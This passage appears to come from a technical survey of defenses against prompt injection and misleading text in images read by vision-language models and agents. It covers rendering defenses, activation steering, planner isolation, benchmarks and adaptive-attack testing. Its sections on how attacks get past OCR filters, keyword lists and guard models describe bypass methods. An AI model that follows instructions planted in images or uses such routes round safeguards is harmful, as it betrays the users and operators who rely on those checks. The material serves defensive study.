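Rendering never made a model more vulnerable in these tests, and it greatly helped Claude Haiku 4.5 against adaptive attacks. But Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed almost fully compromised. For Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the published rates are consistent with just one fewer successful attack out of 42 on each model, so there is little evidence that Pictionary protects the strongest models against a determined attacker.

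The team also compared Pictionary with other defenses, using three attacks that it hadn't tailored to the individual defenses. On GPT-5.4 mini, the attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time against Pictionary and 64.3% of the time against DataSentinel, the detector that found every attack in Sun and colleagues' test.

Pictionary lowers performance more when the model has to copy what it reads exactly. On customer-service tasks without attacks, three models lost only about 1 to 2 points. On repairs to real software, Kimi-K2.6 stayed at 65%, but GPT-5.4 mini fell from 66% to 56% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 66% to 57%. To edit a file, the model must quote the passage it wants to change, and one wrong character makes the edit fail. The share of Haiku's edits that failed because the file didn't contain the quoted passage rose from 0.8% to 37.4%. Copying account numbers carries a similar risk. When Haiku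 transcribed rendered pages, it got 7.3% of the words that contained digits, email addresses or links wrong. Pictionary also raised the price of these longer tasks by 26 to 55%, because providers charge more for an image than for the text it replaces.

### Why attacks through images still succeed

Chen and colleagues' attacks succeeded through images, as did many of the rendered requests in earlier tests. These results are compatible with Pictionary, which shows only that models follow text in images less readily than typed text. They can still follow it often, as Grok 4.3's 64.3% on DirectInject shows. Pictionary also works only by moving words out of the typed input and into an image. Zhang and colleagues state that their defense offers no protection when the attacker's words are already in an image, such as a screenshot or a scanned form.

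Rendered requests succeed for a different reason than embedded instructions do. The user has asked the model to respond to the image, so the text in it only has to avoid triggering a refusal. It doesn't have to override a typed request, as an embedded instruction does.

Training a model to follow harmless instructions in images can also make it more likely to follow planted ones. One experiment fine-tuned three open models on about 12,400 harmless instructions written in images. Planted instructions then succeeded 13 to 19 points more often, although the training data contained no attacks. A provider that trains its model to complete photographed exercise sheets may therefore also make it more likely to follow instructions on a stranger's sign. Adding examples in which the user asks for something else and the model doesn't follow the image's instruction might prevent this, but the experiment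 didn't include any.

### ARGUS steers the model back to the user's request

*ARGUS* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works on a model's internal vectors, so it can protect the model from text that is already in an image. The researchers trained linear probes to tell whether a model was following the user or a planted instruction, and in most layers the probes were right almost every time. A model can therefore follow a planted instruction even when its internal state clearly distinguishes this from following the user.

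ARGUS has three stages, all within the model's normal processing. A probe in the early layers checks whether the input contains a planted instruction. If it finds none, ARGUS does nothing further. Otherwise, ARGUS shifts the model's internal vector in the middle layers toward following the user's instructions. A probe in the late layers then checks the result, and if the model still seems to be following the planted instruction, ARGUS replaces the reply with a refusal.

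The middle stage uses a probe with weights **w** and constant b. For an internal vector **a**, the score **w**·**a** + b is positive when the model seems to be following the planted instruction. ARGUS changes the vector to

$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - \alpha\,\mathbf{w}, \qquad \alpha = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a}+b+\tau}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2}\right)$$

This lowers the score to −τ, a typical value for replies that follow the user. Suppose **w** is (2, 0), b is 0 and τ is 2. A vector of (1.5, 4) has a score of 3, so α is 5/4, and the vector moves to (−1, 4), which has a score of −2. A vector of (−1.5, 4) already has a score of −3, so α is 0 and the vector stays the same. The first piece of the reply gets a push of fixed strength instead. To limit damage to the model's other abilities, the team searched several suitable directions for the one that best preserved correct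 answers to the user.

The table gives results for images on Qwen2-VL-7B, in percent.

| Defense | Planted instruction carried out | User's task correct under attack | User's task correct without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1 | 30.9 | 49.6 |
| General warning about prompt injection | 10.7 | 38.2 | 42.7 |
| Prompt to ignore instructions in the image | 31.5 | 24.5 | 49.4 |
| Training to prefer the user's instruction | 2.3 | 41.1 | 40.7 |
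| Image editor removes the instruction | 0.0 | 48.5 | 49.3 |
| ARGUS | 0.1 | 46.3 | 49.6 |

ARGUS stops nearly every attack and does not reduce performance on clean inputs. Removing the instruction with an image editor works slightly better under attack, but it takes about 13 seconds per image, compared with 3 milliseconds for ARGUS. Prompting the tested model to ignore instructions in the image made it obey them more often, perhaps because the prompt drew attention to them.

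The test was narrow because every attack used the same instruction, to print a random string. ARGUS was trained on different instructions, so it did generalize to a new one. But the results don't show how it would handle a form full of legitimate instructions or a guide that the user wants the model to follow. If the probe misclassified the guide as an attack, ARGUS would steer the model away from its task. ARGUS also needs access to the model's internals.

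### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish some attack success rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The figures closest to a test on screenshots are for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. According to VentureBeat, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, so some test cases must be much harder to attack than others.

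Browser agents do better. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each test environment and reports that 8.0% of the attacks Claude Opus 4.5 encountered succeeded, or 1.4% with improved safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of zero against Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) states that the company's latest models have saturated commonly used robustness tests, meaning they score too well for the tests to reveal much.

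None of these rates covers images alone. A browser agent can receive a page's text along with a screenshot, so a low rate may partly reflect resistance to commands in that text. Someone choosing a model to read photographed receipts would need separate figures for text that appears only in the image.

### Limiting what an agent may do

Since a model may still follow text planted in an image, developers can limit what it is able to do. An assistant that only adds up receipts doesn't need permission to send money, and one that does send money can ask the user to confirm each payment. Asking helped when the Pictionary team tested Claude Haiku 4.5 with its default prompt. No attack succeeded, often because the model put off payments whose details were unclear. The team then instructed the model to act without asking for clarification, and used that setting for its results.

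A stricter approach hides the screen from the part of the system that makes decisions. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026), a language model writes a complete plan from the user's request alone, with branches for situations that might arise. A separate VLM then reads the screen and answers the questions in the plan, such as where a button is or whether a cookie notice is visible. Text on the screen can't add an action to the plan. However, the system keeps at most 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a set of computer tasks. An attacker can still use a fake button to deceive the VLM and send the agent down a harmful branch that the plan already contains.

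Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, plan one action at a time instead. In their example, a shop owner asks an agent to copy a customer's review into a product's Description field, and the review contains a request to put it in the Title field. The system first masks untrusted parts of the page, such as reviews and advertisements. Using only what remains, it writes a short program that fixes what it will ask about the masked content and how it may use the answer. The resulting action is

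$$a = f_{\text{act}}\!\left(o^{T},\, f_{\text{end}}(o^{U})\right)$$

where o^T is the trusted part of the screen and o^U the untrusted part. Here f_end extracts the review's text, and f_act types that text into the Description field. The review therefore controls what the agent types but not where it goes. The system also uses the masked screen to find the field, so a misleading advertisement can't redirect the click.

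Across 6,000 runs on website tasks without attacks, Secure-CUA completed 53.55% of tasks, compared with 55.12% for an unprotected agent and 13.17% for a version of Foerster and colleagues' design. The claim of security rests on a proof, which assumes that the system correctly labels everything an attacker controls as untrusted. A web page's code can supply those labels, but a photograph has no such code, so a developer would have to treat the whole photograph as untrusted.

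These limits don't ensure that the data is correct. If someone alters the total on a receipt, an agent with perfectly restricted permissions will still enter the wrong amount. The limits also work poorly for tasks like following the printer guide, because a planner that isn't allowed to read the guide can't know its steps. Foerster and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of such designs. For those tasks, a developer could let the agent choose from a short list of permitted actions based on the guide, and have the user approve anything else.

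## Reading text when the question needs it

A model that reads selectively uses text in a picture only when the question depends on it. Limits on an agent's actions don't ensure this. The answer to "How strong are these tablets?" would change if the medicine box listed 10 mg per tablet instead of 5 mg. But a model asked to identify the mug should ignore the note on it, because the object is the same whether the note says "clock" or "lamp".

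A vision-language model needs to use the text in an image for some questions and ignore it for others. A model that always trusts text calls a mug labeled "clock" a clock, but one that always ignores text can't give a dosage or say which line on a chart belongs to which country, because only the labels show that. A self-driving car may need the text and the rest of the scene at once, using the speed limit sign to choose its speed and the rest of the scene to avoid hitting a pedestrian.

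### When the text is relevant but false

Suppose someone has changed the dosage on the medicine box from 5 mg to 50 mg. If the user asks what the label says, the right answer is "50 mg". If the user asks how much to take, the model still needs the label, but the dosage on it is wrong, and only other evidence, such as a leaflet in the same photograph, could reveal the change.

In *SIGNPOST-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 20 VLMs where photographs were taken. Street signs and shop names are relevant to that question, as are the buildings and landscape. They made four edited versions of each of 5,111 scenes. A guess that is d kilometers off scores 100e^(−0.005d), so an error of 138 km scores 50. The table gives the average score across the 20 models.

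| Version of the scene | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original text | 47.1 |
| Text replaced with other text that suits the place | 44.4 |
| Text removed | 37.7 |
| Unrelated text | 30.7 |
| Text that names a place elsewhere | 29.9 |

Removing the text lowered every model's score, but false signs lowered scores more. Based on these averages, erasing all signs would raise the overall score only if more than about 55% of pictures had signs naming the wrong place. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which they may not be if an attacker chooses the false location.

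Unrelated text did almost as much damage as a false place name, probably because it was in another language, and language is also a clue to location.

A prompt that warned of conflicts between text and scene didn't reliably help the two models that received it. With the warning, the share of conflicts detected rose from 14.2% to 49.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 32.8% to 19.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Neither model improved at both detecting conflicts and locating the scene.

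Video makes the comparison harder. As *VisualTrust* (2026) points out, a model that samples frames may catch a brief false caption but miss much of the evidence against it, which can be spread over the whole clip.

### Two kinds of question about one scene

Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) introduced RIO-Bench in *Read or Ignore?* to test whether a model can switch between using text and ignoring it. They started with the reading questions in TextVQA, whose photographs come from Open Images. Because Open Images also lists the objects in each picture, they could write a question about an object in the same scene. They then added false text to the photographs without covering the original writing.

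| Question | Clean picture | Picture with false text |
|---|---|---|
| About an object | Name the object | Name the object and disregard the added word |
| About text | Read the original text | Read the original text and disregard the added text |

The training set has 21,953 scenes and the test set has 3,166. Each scene has eleven versions, eight with object questions and three with text questions, because the attacks vary in difficulty and the object questions come in two formats. In the multiple-choice format, the model picks one of four objects, and the score is its accuracy. Ten people answered each text question, and a model's reply earns full credit if it matches at least three of their answers.

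In the open-ended format, the model lists the objects it sees, and CLIP's text encoder then finds the five object names closest to the reply. The reply gains 1 point if a correct name is among them and loses 1 if the false word is. A correct reply can lose a point when the false word names a similar object, since that name may be among the five closest even if the model never mentioned it. After training, one model answered 99.2% of the hardest multiple-choice questions correctly but scored only 44.2 on the open-ended version.

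Waseda and colleagues tested six open VLMs with 2 to 13 billion parameters. Without a defense, the models answered 92 to 97% of multiple-choice object questions correctly on clean pictures, but only 51 to 74% on attacked ones. Accuracy on text questions fell by 4 to 9 points when the picture also contained a false answer.

### How an average can hide a model that never reads

A plain average over the eleven versions would give object questions almost three times the weight of text questions. The scores below are invented.

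| Model | Object questions, attacked | Text questions | Average of eleven versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 60 | 85 | 66.8 |
| Never reads | 98 | 0 | 71.3 |
| Modest selective defense | 66 | 84 | 70.9 |

A model that can't read anything ranks first when models are scored only on recognizing objects. Waseda and colleagues expose this problem by reporting separate scores for recognizing objects and reading text. Liu and colleagues' test of switching off attention heads couldn't have revealed it, because it covered only object recognition.

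The paired scenes also allow a stricter score. Let oᵢ be 1 if the model answers the object question about scene i correctly, and rᵢ be 1 if it answers the text question correctly. Each is 0 otherwise. The share of scenes on which it gets both right is

$$\text{Pair score} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} o_i\,r_i$$

This score can't exceed the lower of the two separate scores, so the model that never reads gets 0. *DocIntent* (2026) applies a similar rule to documents photographed under four conditions, and counts a question only if the model answers it correctly in all four.

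### Training on both kinds of question

Waseda and colleagues' defense, Read-or-Ignore Robust Training, fine-tunes a VLM on 16,000 attacked examples. Half ask about objects and half ask about text. For a picture x, a question q and a correct answer made of pieces y₁ to y_m, training minimizes

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{m}\log p(y_k \mid x, q, y_1,\ldots,y_{k-1})$$

This is the usual loss for teaching a model to write a given answer, so the selective behavior has to come from the data. Ignoring all writing would fail on the text questions and trusting all of it would fail on the object questions, so the model has to use the question to lower the loss on both. The team froze the original weights and trained small matrices added to them, which took 2.5 hours on one data-center graphics processor for LLaVA-1.5 7B.

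As a baseline, the team trained the same models on 16,000 attacked object questions and no text questions. They also tested a prompt based on Cheng and colleagues' describe-first method. Each cell below gives percent accuracy on attacked multiple-choice object questions, then on clean text questions.

| Model | No defense | Describe-first prompt | Trained on object questions | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
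| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 73.7, 49.5 | 71.4, 46.1 | 98.1, 30.3 | 97.9, 53.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 68.3, 54.5 | 78.7, 50.5 | 97.6, 15.3 | 97.0, 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 65.9, 84.6 | 76.1, 71.4 | 99.0, 80.9 | 98.5, 84.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 72.4, 84.0 | 64.0, 72.1 | 98.7, 68.5 | 98.7, 84.1 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 59.2, 65.5 | 73.8, 70.0 | 98.8, 58.5 | 98.6, 81.3 |
| SmolVLM 2B | 51.3, 72.3 | 57.6, 71.1 | 94.9, 35.4 | 93.3, 68.9 |

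Adding text questions to the training data lowers accuracy on attacked objects by at most 1.6 points and preserves nearly all of the models' reading ability. The mixed training also helps models choose between true and false text. On attacked text questions, it raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 78.1% to 85.3%, while training on object questions alone lowered it to 72.8%.

The reading ability mostly carried over to other material. Qwen2.5-VL averaged 85.1 on four tests with diagrams, charts, documents and infographics before the mixed training and 84.7 after it, but 77.6 after training on object questions alone. Llama's average rose from 53.6 to 72.9, but better reading probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Training on object questions alone also raised its average, to 64.5, so the model may simply have learned to give short answers in the expected form.

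Some scores under attack are suspiciously high, exceeding those on clean pictures. After the mixed training, Qwen2.5-VL scored 98.0% on clean object questions and 99.2% on the hardest attacked ones. In the multiple-choice format, the added word is always one of the wrong options, so a model can read it and rule that option out. On Cheng and colleagues' pictures, where the questions have only two options, LLaVA-1.5 7B likewise scored 86.3% on clean pictures and 91.7% on attacked ones. Alternatively, attacked pictures may have been more familiar than clean ones because the training contained only attacked pictures.

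If the models have learned that an added word is always false, they might reject a correct label, such as a handwritten "tea" on a tin of tea. Testing them on pictures with correct labels would show whether they do. The object questions in RIO-Bench also use only two fixed wordings, so a model could learn to ignore text whenever it recognizes one of them. On Cheng and colleagues' differently worded questions, the defense still raised accuracy under attack, from 73.9% to 98.0% for Qwen2.5-VL but only from 48.5% to 62.5% for LLaVA-1.5 13B.

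Training only the language model worked almost as well as training the whole VLM. Training only the image encoder failed, and Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on attacked objects fell to 62.3%, below its score with no defense. Waseda and colleagues conclude that the decision to use text depends mainly on the language model's reasoning. Another, simpler reason for the failure is that the image encoder in most VLMs processes the picture without the question, so it produces the same vectors whether the question is "What is this object?" or "What does the note say?"

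### Giving the question to the image encoder

*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* removes that limitation. Its method, LIVE, modifies encoders from the SigLIP family, which resemble CLIP:

1. A frozen text encoder turns the instruction into a vector.
2. A small trained layer converts this vector into extra inputs for the image encoder.
3. The image encoder processes these inputs together with the patches of the picture, so the instruction can affect what it extracts.
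4. LIVE compares the resulting image vector with the vectors of candidate answers and picks the closest.

For training, the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote questions and answers about ImageNet pictures, which gave about 16.4 million examples. Let **z**ᵢ be the vector for picture i with its question, and **a**ⱼ the vector for answer j. Training minimizes the average over all combinations in a batch of

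$$-\log \sigma\!\left(y_{ij}\,(t\,\mathbf{z}_i\cdot\mathbf{a}_j+b)\right)$$

where y_ij is 1 if the answer belongs to that picture and question and −1 otherwise, σ is the logistic function, and t and b are learned numbers. The loss pulls each image vector toward the answer to its own question. The mug with the note should therefore get a vector near "mug" for one question and near "clock" for another.

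Two tests used ImageNet pictures with the name of a wrong category added. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | SigLIP 2 | LIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Name the object despite the text | 48.31 | 51.48 |
| Name the written word | 10.48 | 38.99 |

LIVE is much better at reading text on request, though it still gets most of the words wrong. It gains only 3 points at ignoring text. This may be partly because the instruction told it to "ignore" the text, which is close to a negation, and the paper lists negation among the things that current text encoders may handle poorly. LIVE may also be weaker at ordinary classification. On clean ImageNet images, a LIVE model scored 49.32% with no instruction and 68.18% with the best instruction the team found. Without clean scores for both encoders under the same conditions, the 3-point gain doesn't show how much of the attack's damage LIVE prevents.

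LIVE's encoder has to process the picture again for every new question, so a photo library can't store one vector per picture and reuse it the way it can with Defense-Prefix. LIVE also chooses from a list of answers rather than writing its own. Its vectors could in principle feed a language model, but these results don't show whether the combination would resist attacks better than a VLM with selective training.

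### What reading tests miss

A defense can preserve a model's score on reading tests and still damage the details that users need. *Describe Anything Model for Visual Question Answering on Text-rich Images* (2025) lists the usual scoring rules.

| Test | Material | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | Text in photographs | Agreement with people's answers |
| DocVQA and InfographicVQA | Documents and infographics | Similarity of spelling (ANLS) |
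| ChartQA | Charts | Numbers may be off by up to 5% |

ANLS stands for average normalized Levenshtein similarity. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. For a reply â and a correct answer b, the score is

$$s(\hat{a},b) = \begin{cases} 1-d & \text{if } d<0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad d = \frac{\text{Levenshtein distance}}{\text{length of the longer string}}$$

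ANLS averages this over all questions, using the best match when a question has several accepted answers. The rule is lenient so that a small spelling error doesn't count as a complete failure. On an invoice, though, a wrong reply can score higher than a correct one. If the total is "1,250.00" and the model reads "7,250.00", one character in eight is wrong and the reply scores 0.875. The correct reply "$1,250" would score 0 if "1,250.00" were the only accepted answer.

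Suppose a model reads 100 such totals perfectly, and a defense then makes it misread one digit in each of ten totals. A tenth of the totals are now wrong, but ANLS falls only from 100 to 98.75. The retention that Lu and colleagues report for QuISE is partly based on ANLS, so it doesn't show how many numbers the model still reads exactly right.

ChartQA's 5% tolerance makes sense for estimating the height of a bar but not for reading a printed label. It accepts 1925 when the correct year is 2020. ChartQAPro, a related test, requires the exact year.

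In a medical example from *Where is this coming from?* (Nourbakhsh, Parekh and colleagues, 2025), the correct answer is "up to 12 milligrams". The reply "up to 1z milligrams" scores 0.95, while "up to 12 mgs" scores 0.58. The paper proposes combining an exact match for numbers with a check that the answer appears in the right place on the page. With the paper's preferred weights, the "1z" reply still scores 0.75 because its location is right. A location check also can't detect a false number written over the real one.

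A developer whose system reads invoices could weight errors by their consequences. In a test on 500 scanned invoices, *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds 3 penalty points for a wrong number or date, 2 for a wrong field or item, and 1 for other errors such as misspellings. The developer also needs to count refusals separately, because otherwise refusing to read a harmless form scores the same as misreading it.

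Ordinary tests can also miss a model's tendency to replace what is written with what the scene suggests. In *When VLMs Trust Context*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tested 15 VLMs on clearly printed misspellings in scenes that suggested the usual word, such as "dolphiin" beside a dolphin. Asked only for the text in a marked box, the models still gave the usual spelling in 8 to 59% of cases. This is the reverse of a typographic attack, because the scene overrides the writing. A defense that trains a model to rely more on the scene could make this error more common. The error would matter most for unusual strings such as drug names and serial numbers.

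GPT-5.2 corrected 29.6% of the misspellings in full pictures, but only 5.6% in pictures cropped to the marked text. A developer could therefore crop the picture when a user asks for an exact transcription and keep the whole scene for other questions.

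## Testing defenses against attackers who adapt

Most tests of these defenses use attacks not designed to beat them. Someone who knows that smart glasses blur suspicious text, or that a service runs OCR on every upload, can look for text that gets past that step. In an adaptive test, researchers finalize the defense and disclose how it works, and an attacker then searches for inputs that beat it. The attacker can be a person, a program or both. Disclosure keeps the test realistic because a defense seldom stays secret. People can read the paper, download the code or work out the defense from how the system responds.

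### Replayed, transferred and adaptive attacks

Two easier tests often stand in for an adaptive one.

| Test | Where the attacks come from | Whom it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | An existing collection, such as SCAM | Someone who reuses known attacks |
| Transfer | A search against another system, usually the undefended model | Someone who doesn't know about the defense |
| Adaptive | A search against the defended system | Someone who knows about the defense or can test against it |

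Suppose there are N test cases, and gᵢ(a) is 1 if input a achieves the attacker's goal in case i against the defended system. A replay test tries one old attack aᵢ per case, while an adaptive test tries a whole set of inputs Sᵢ:

$$R_{\text{replay}} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i(a_i), \qquad R_{\text{adaptive}} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{a\,\in\,S_i} g_i(a)$$

The maximum means a case counts as lost if any input in Sᵢ succeeds. Trying more inputs can raise the adaptive rate but never lower it, so the measured rate is a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve. If Sᵢ includes the old attack, the adaptive rate can't be lower than the replay rate, so a paper that reports a lower adaptive rate probably used a weak search.

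Fixed and adaptive attacks can have very different success rates against the same defense. With Pictionary, a defense that renders untrusted text as an image, seven fixed attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.4 mini on DirectInject, but a pool that included attacks tuned to the images succeeded in 17.8% of cases. Zhang and colleagues, who developed Pictionary, tested tuned attacks because Nasr and colleagues had found in 2025 that adaptive attackers can break a broad range of defenses that look effective against fixed attacks.

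### Twenty attempts at 5 percent

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

$$P_n = 1-(1-p)^n$$

For a 5% chance per attempt and 20 attempts, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
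| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

If a defense reduces the chance that each attempt succeeds from 5% to 1%, the attacker needs about 100 attempts instead of 20 for the same result. This helps considerably against someone who tapes up signs by hand, but does little against a program that can make 100 attempts quickly.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If a system always gives the same answer to the same image, sending that image 20 times still has only a 5% chance of success. Cases also differ in difficulty. If an attempt has a 10% chance in half of the cases and no chance in the rest, the average is still 5%, but 20 attempts succeed in only 44% of cases. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 with up to 200 attempts show this effect.

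Adaptive attackers try to learn from each failure, so the formula for independent attempts can greatly understate the danger. For example, an attacker whose chance of success starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point after each failure has about a 96% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts.

A provider can limit attempts by suspending accounts that keep triggering its filter. This helps most against rendered requests, because the attacker has to submit them through an account. It helps less if the attacker can download the same model and search for a working attack privately. It also helps less against instructions embedded in a public web page, because every agent that visits gives the attacker a new attempt, and each visit comes from a different, innocent user.

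### When a defense's assumptions fail

OCR filters rely on the OCR program reading everything the model reads. The numbers below are from an invented example of 100 images, each containing one line of text.

| | OCR reads the text | OCR misses the text |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the text | 94 | 3 |
| Model misses the text | 1 | 2 |

OCR reads the text in 95% of the images, and the model reads it in 97%. On ordinary uploads, the OCR filter misses only 3 of the 97 lines that the model could act on. But an attacker can concentrate on images like those 3, and the filter will miss every one. To judge this risk, a developer needs to know how many images only the model can read, which can't be calculated from the two accuracy figures.

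Models can act on text that is hard to read. In *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, Song, Han and colleagues (2026) found that all ten models they tested complied more often with harmful requests when the requests appeared in degraded but still largely legible images than when they were typed. The study measured the models' own refusals, so it doesn't show how often a separate OCR program would have missed the same text. But OCR is most likely to fail on hard-to-read text, which was also the main reason the keyword list in *MPIDetector* missed attacks.

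One remedy is to have the model that answers the question also screen the text in the image. Song and colleagues propose a prompt that makes the model transcribe the image, judge the transcript, and only then answer, and they report that this reduces the problem. A developer could also compare the model's transcript with the OCR program's and hold back any image where the model finds words that OCR missed. Many of those images would be harmless handwritten notes, so the system would need to respond with something milder than a refusal.

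QuISE keeps the undefended answer if any of its steps fails, such as when OCR finds no text, so an attacker only has to disrupt one step to bypass the defense. Refusing to answer after a failure would remove that weakness, but honest users would then also get no answer after an ordinary software error.

Some filters check each image as if it held the whole message. In *MMAligner*, LLaVA-1.5 almost never refused harmful requests that were split between a picture and typed words. A filter that scores each image alone would presumably have the same trouble with a conversation that contains several images, though this is an inference from how such filters work rather than a measured result. Keeping earlier images and messages in view would help, but it would also slow the checks and create more chances for a false alarm.

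Keyword lists catch harmful text only when it contains listed words, so an attacker can get past them by using a synonym or replacing a word with a photograph. A guard model that accepts images can catch the substitution only if it recognizes what the photograph shows, and Llama Guard 3 Vision seldom recognized weapons.

A service that receives many images might also watch for repeated words. Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025), in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, found that attacks could mislead CLIP without ever repeating a word across a set of images, and that their best strategy improved success by 21% over choosing words at random. They didn't test the attacks against an actual filter, so we don't know how many it would catch. They also explain that a service can't simply block every image that contains text, because about half of the images in LAION-2B, a large collection of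 images and captions from the web, contain some.

Finally, a person or model checking text for signs of an attack assumes that false text looks out of place. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* found that embedded instructions usually succeeded when they looked like an ordinary part of the page. The evidence on misleading labels is more mixed. In tests by Lu and colleagues, Artifact-aware Prompting helped all four models on SceneTAP, whose false text suits the scene, and with GPT-4.1-mini it did slightly better there than QuISE (93.4% against 92.4%). It helped much less on the self-generated attacks. Text that only suits its surroundings may therefore be easier to catch than text that gives a believable answer to the question.

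### PP3D before and after retraining

In *PP3D*, King, Ozen and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that warns people about scam pages, such as fake virus alerts and fake software downloads. It protects people rather than VLMs, but it resembles the filters that combine OCR with a classifier. The extension takes a screenshot and extracts the text with OCR. One small network turns the screenshot into 576 numbers, another turns the text into 128, and a final network uses both to decide whether the page is a scam.

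In ordinary tests, with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless pages, PP3D detected over 99% of scam pages. It still detected 97.8% of 137 screenshots that the team collected months after the training data, from ten new scam campaigns. That was a demanding test by the standards of most studies of typographic attacks because the campaigns were new, but none of the scammers had designed their pages to beat PP3D.

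The team then attacked PP3D itself, changing the picture and the text together at five levels of strength. The attacker knew the internals of the network that processes the picture but not of the one that processes the text. Afterward, the team retrained PP3D on a mixture of unaltered pages and pages altered at all five levels (adversarial training). The table gives the share of scam pages detected at the same 1% false-alarm rate.

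| Strength of the changes | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Level 1 | 0.968 | 0.998 |
| Level 2 | 0.816 | 0.998 |
| Level 3 | 0.840 | 0.998 |
| Level 4 | 0.564 | 0.982 |
| Level 5 | 0.040 | 0.994 |

A detector that scored perfectly on unaltered pages found only 4% of the scams under the strongest combined changes. This figure may somewhat overstate the danger. King and colleagues rewrote the extracted text directly to imitate OCR errors, whereas a real scammer would have to cause those errors by changing the page, and may have less control over them. The strongest changes to the picture were also clearly visible, which could put off some victims. At level 4 the changes were less conspicuous, and PP3D still missed 44% of the pages.

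Retraining restored detection to 0.994, but the test used the same five levels of change as the training. The paper doesn't say whether the team tuned new attacks to the retrained model. If it reused attacks tuned to the old model, the last column measures how well those attacks transfer to the new one, and a scammer with a copy of the new model might do much better. The retrained model also detected more pages at level 5 than at level 4, which is odd. An attacker allowed to make large changes can also make small ones, so the strongest level 5 attack should be at least as hard to detect as the strongest level 4 attack. The model may have learned to recognize heavy alteration instead of becoming harder to fool.

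In the survey *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, Fu (2026) describes adversarial training as effective but computationally intensive and warns that it may not protect against every kind of attack. The survey mostly concerns attacks too subtle for people to notice. King and colleagues themselves expect to keep collecting new scam pages and retraining.

### What the main evaluations tested

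The table covers defenses against misleading labels and embedded instructions, along with PP3D. The first four rows use tests by Lu and colleagues, who replayed fixed collections against all four defenses. "Attack errors" are errors caused by the attacks.

| Defense | What the attacker knew about it | Attacks re-tuned to it? | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-Prefix | Nothing | No | 61% of attack errors |
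| *Dyslexify* | Nothing | No | 42% of attack errors |
| Artifact-aware Prompting | Nothing | No | 71–81% of attack errors |
| QuISE | Nothing | No | 25–32% of attack errors |
| Text Attribution Score, by Liu and colleagues | Nothing | No | 29% of RTA-100 pictures wrong |
| Seven simple defenses in *Repeat-After-Me* | Nothing | No, transfer only | 3–65% of attacks succeeded |
| Pictionary | Could query the defended agent, but not told how it rendered text | Yes | 10–98% of cases lost, depending on the model |
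| PP3D, before retraining | Internals of the picture network | Picture changes only | 96% of scam pages missed at level 5 |
| PP3D, after retraining | Not stated | Not stated | 0.6% of scam pages missed at level 5 |

Readers can't use the last column to rank the defenses, because the rows count different things and the attackers put in very different amounts of effort. QuISE's 25% comes from an easier test than Pictionary's 10%. None of the attacks on the first six defenses were designed to beat them, so those rows show how well each defense handles existing attacks. Those results are still useful, because accidental labels and copied attacks don't adapt, and there is no reason to run a harder test on a defense that fails against them.

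Pictionary comes closest to meeting the definition of an adaptive test because both programs and paid experts searched for attacks against the defended agent, but it falls short of full disclosure.

Liu and colleagues describe their method as a static defense against a static family of attacks. An adaptive attacker, they say, could plausibly target forms of text that the chosen heads don't respond to, or heads that the defense leaves on. They call their gate "adaptive" to mean that the defense adjusts to each picture, not that it has been tested against an adaptive attacker.

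### The value of making attacks expensive

Defenders can reply that a defense doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful. If each attempt takes time t and independently succeeds with probability p, the first success takes an average of t/p. With five-minute attempts, a defense that reduces p from 50% to 5% raises that average from 10 minutes to 100. That would deter a prankster but not someone who stands to gain a large bank transfer.

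The experts who attacked Pictionary cost about $20,000. Few people would spend that much to make one stranger's shopping agent misbehave, but an attacker may need to pay only once. If a successful attack works on 100,000 users of the same agent, it costs 20 cents per victim, and anyone who copies it pays nothing to find it. Programs can also replace much of the experts' labor.

The reply is therefore most convincing when attacks are hard to copy, when the provider can count and limit attempts, and when it can change the defense soon after an attack succeeds. A handwritten label aimed at one robot in one kitchen is fairly hard to copy, while an instruction aimed at a popular browser agent is usually easy to copy. The severity of the harm also matters, since an occasional successful attack is tolerable if it produces a slanted description but not if it leads a blind person into traffic.

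Raising the attacker's costs also has to be worth the loss of reading accuracy for everyone else.

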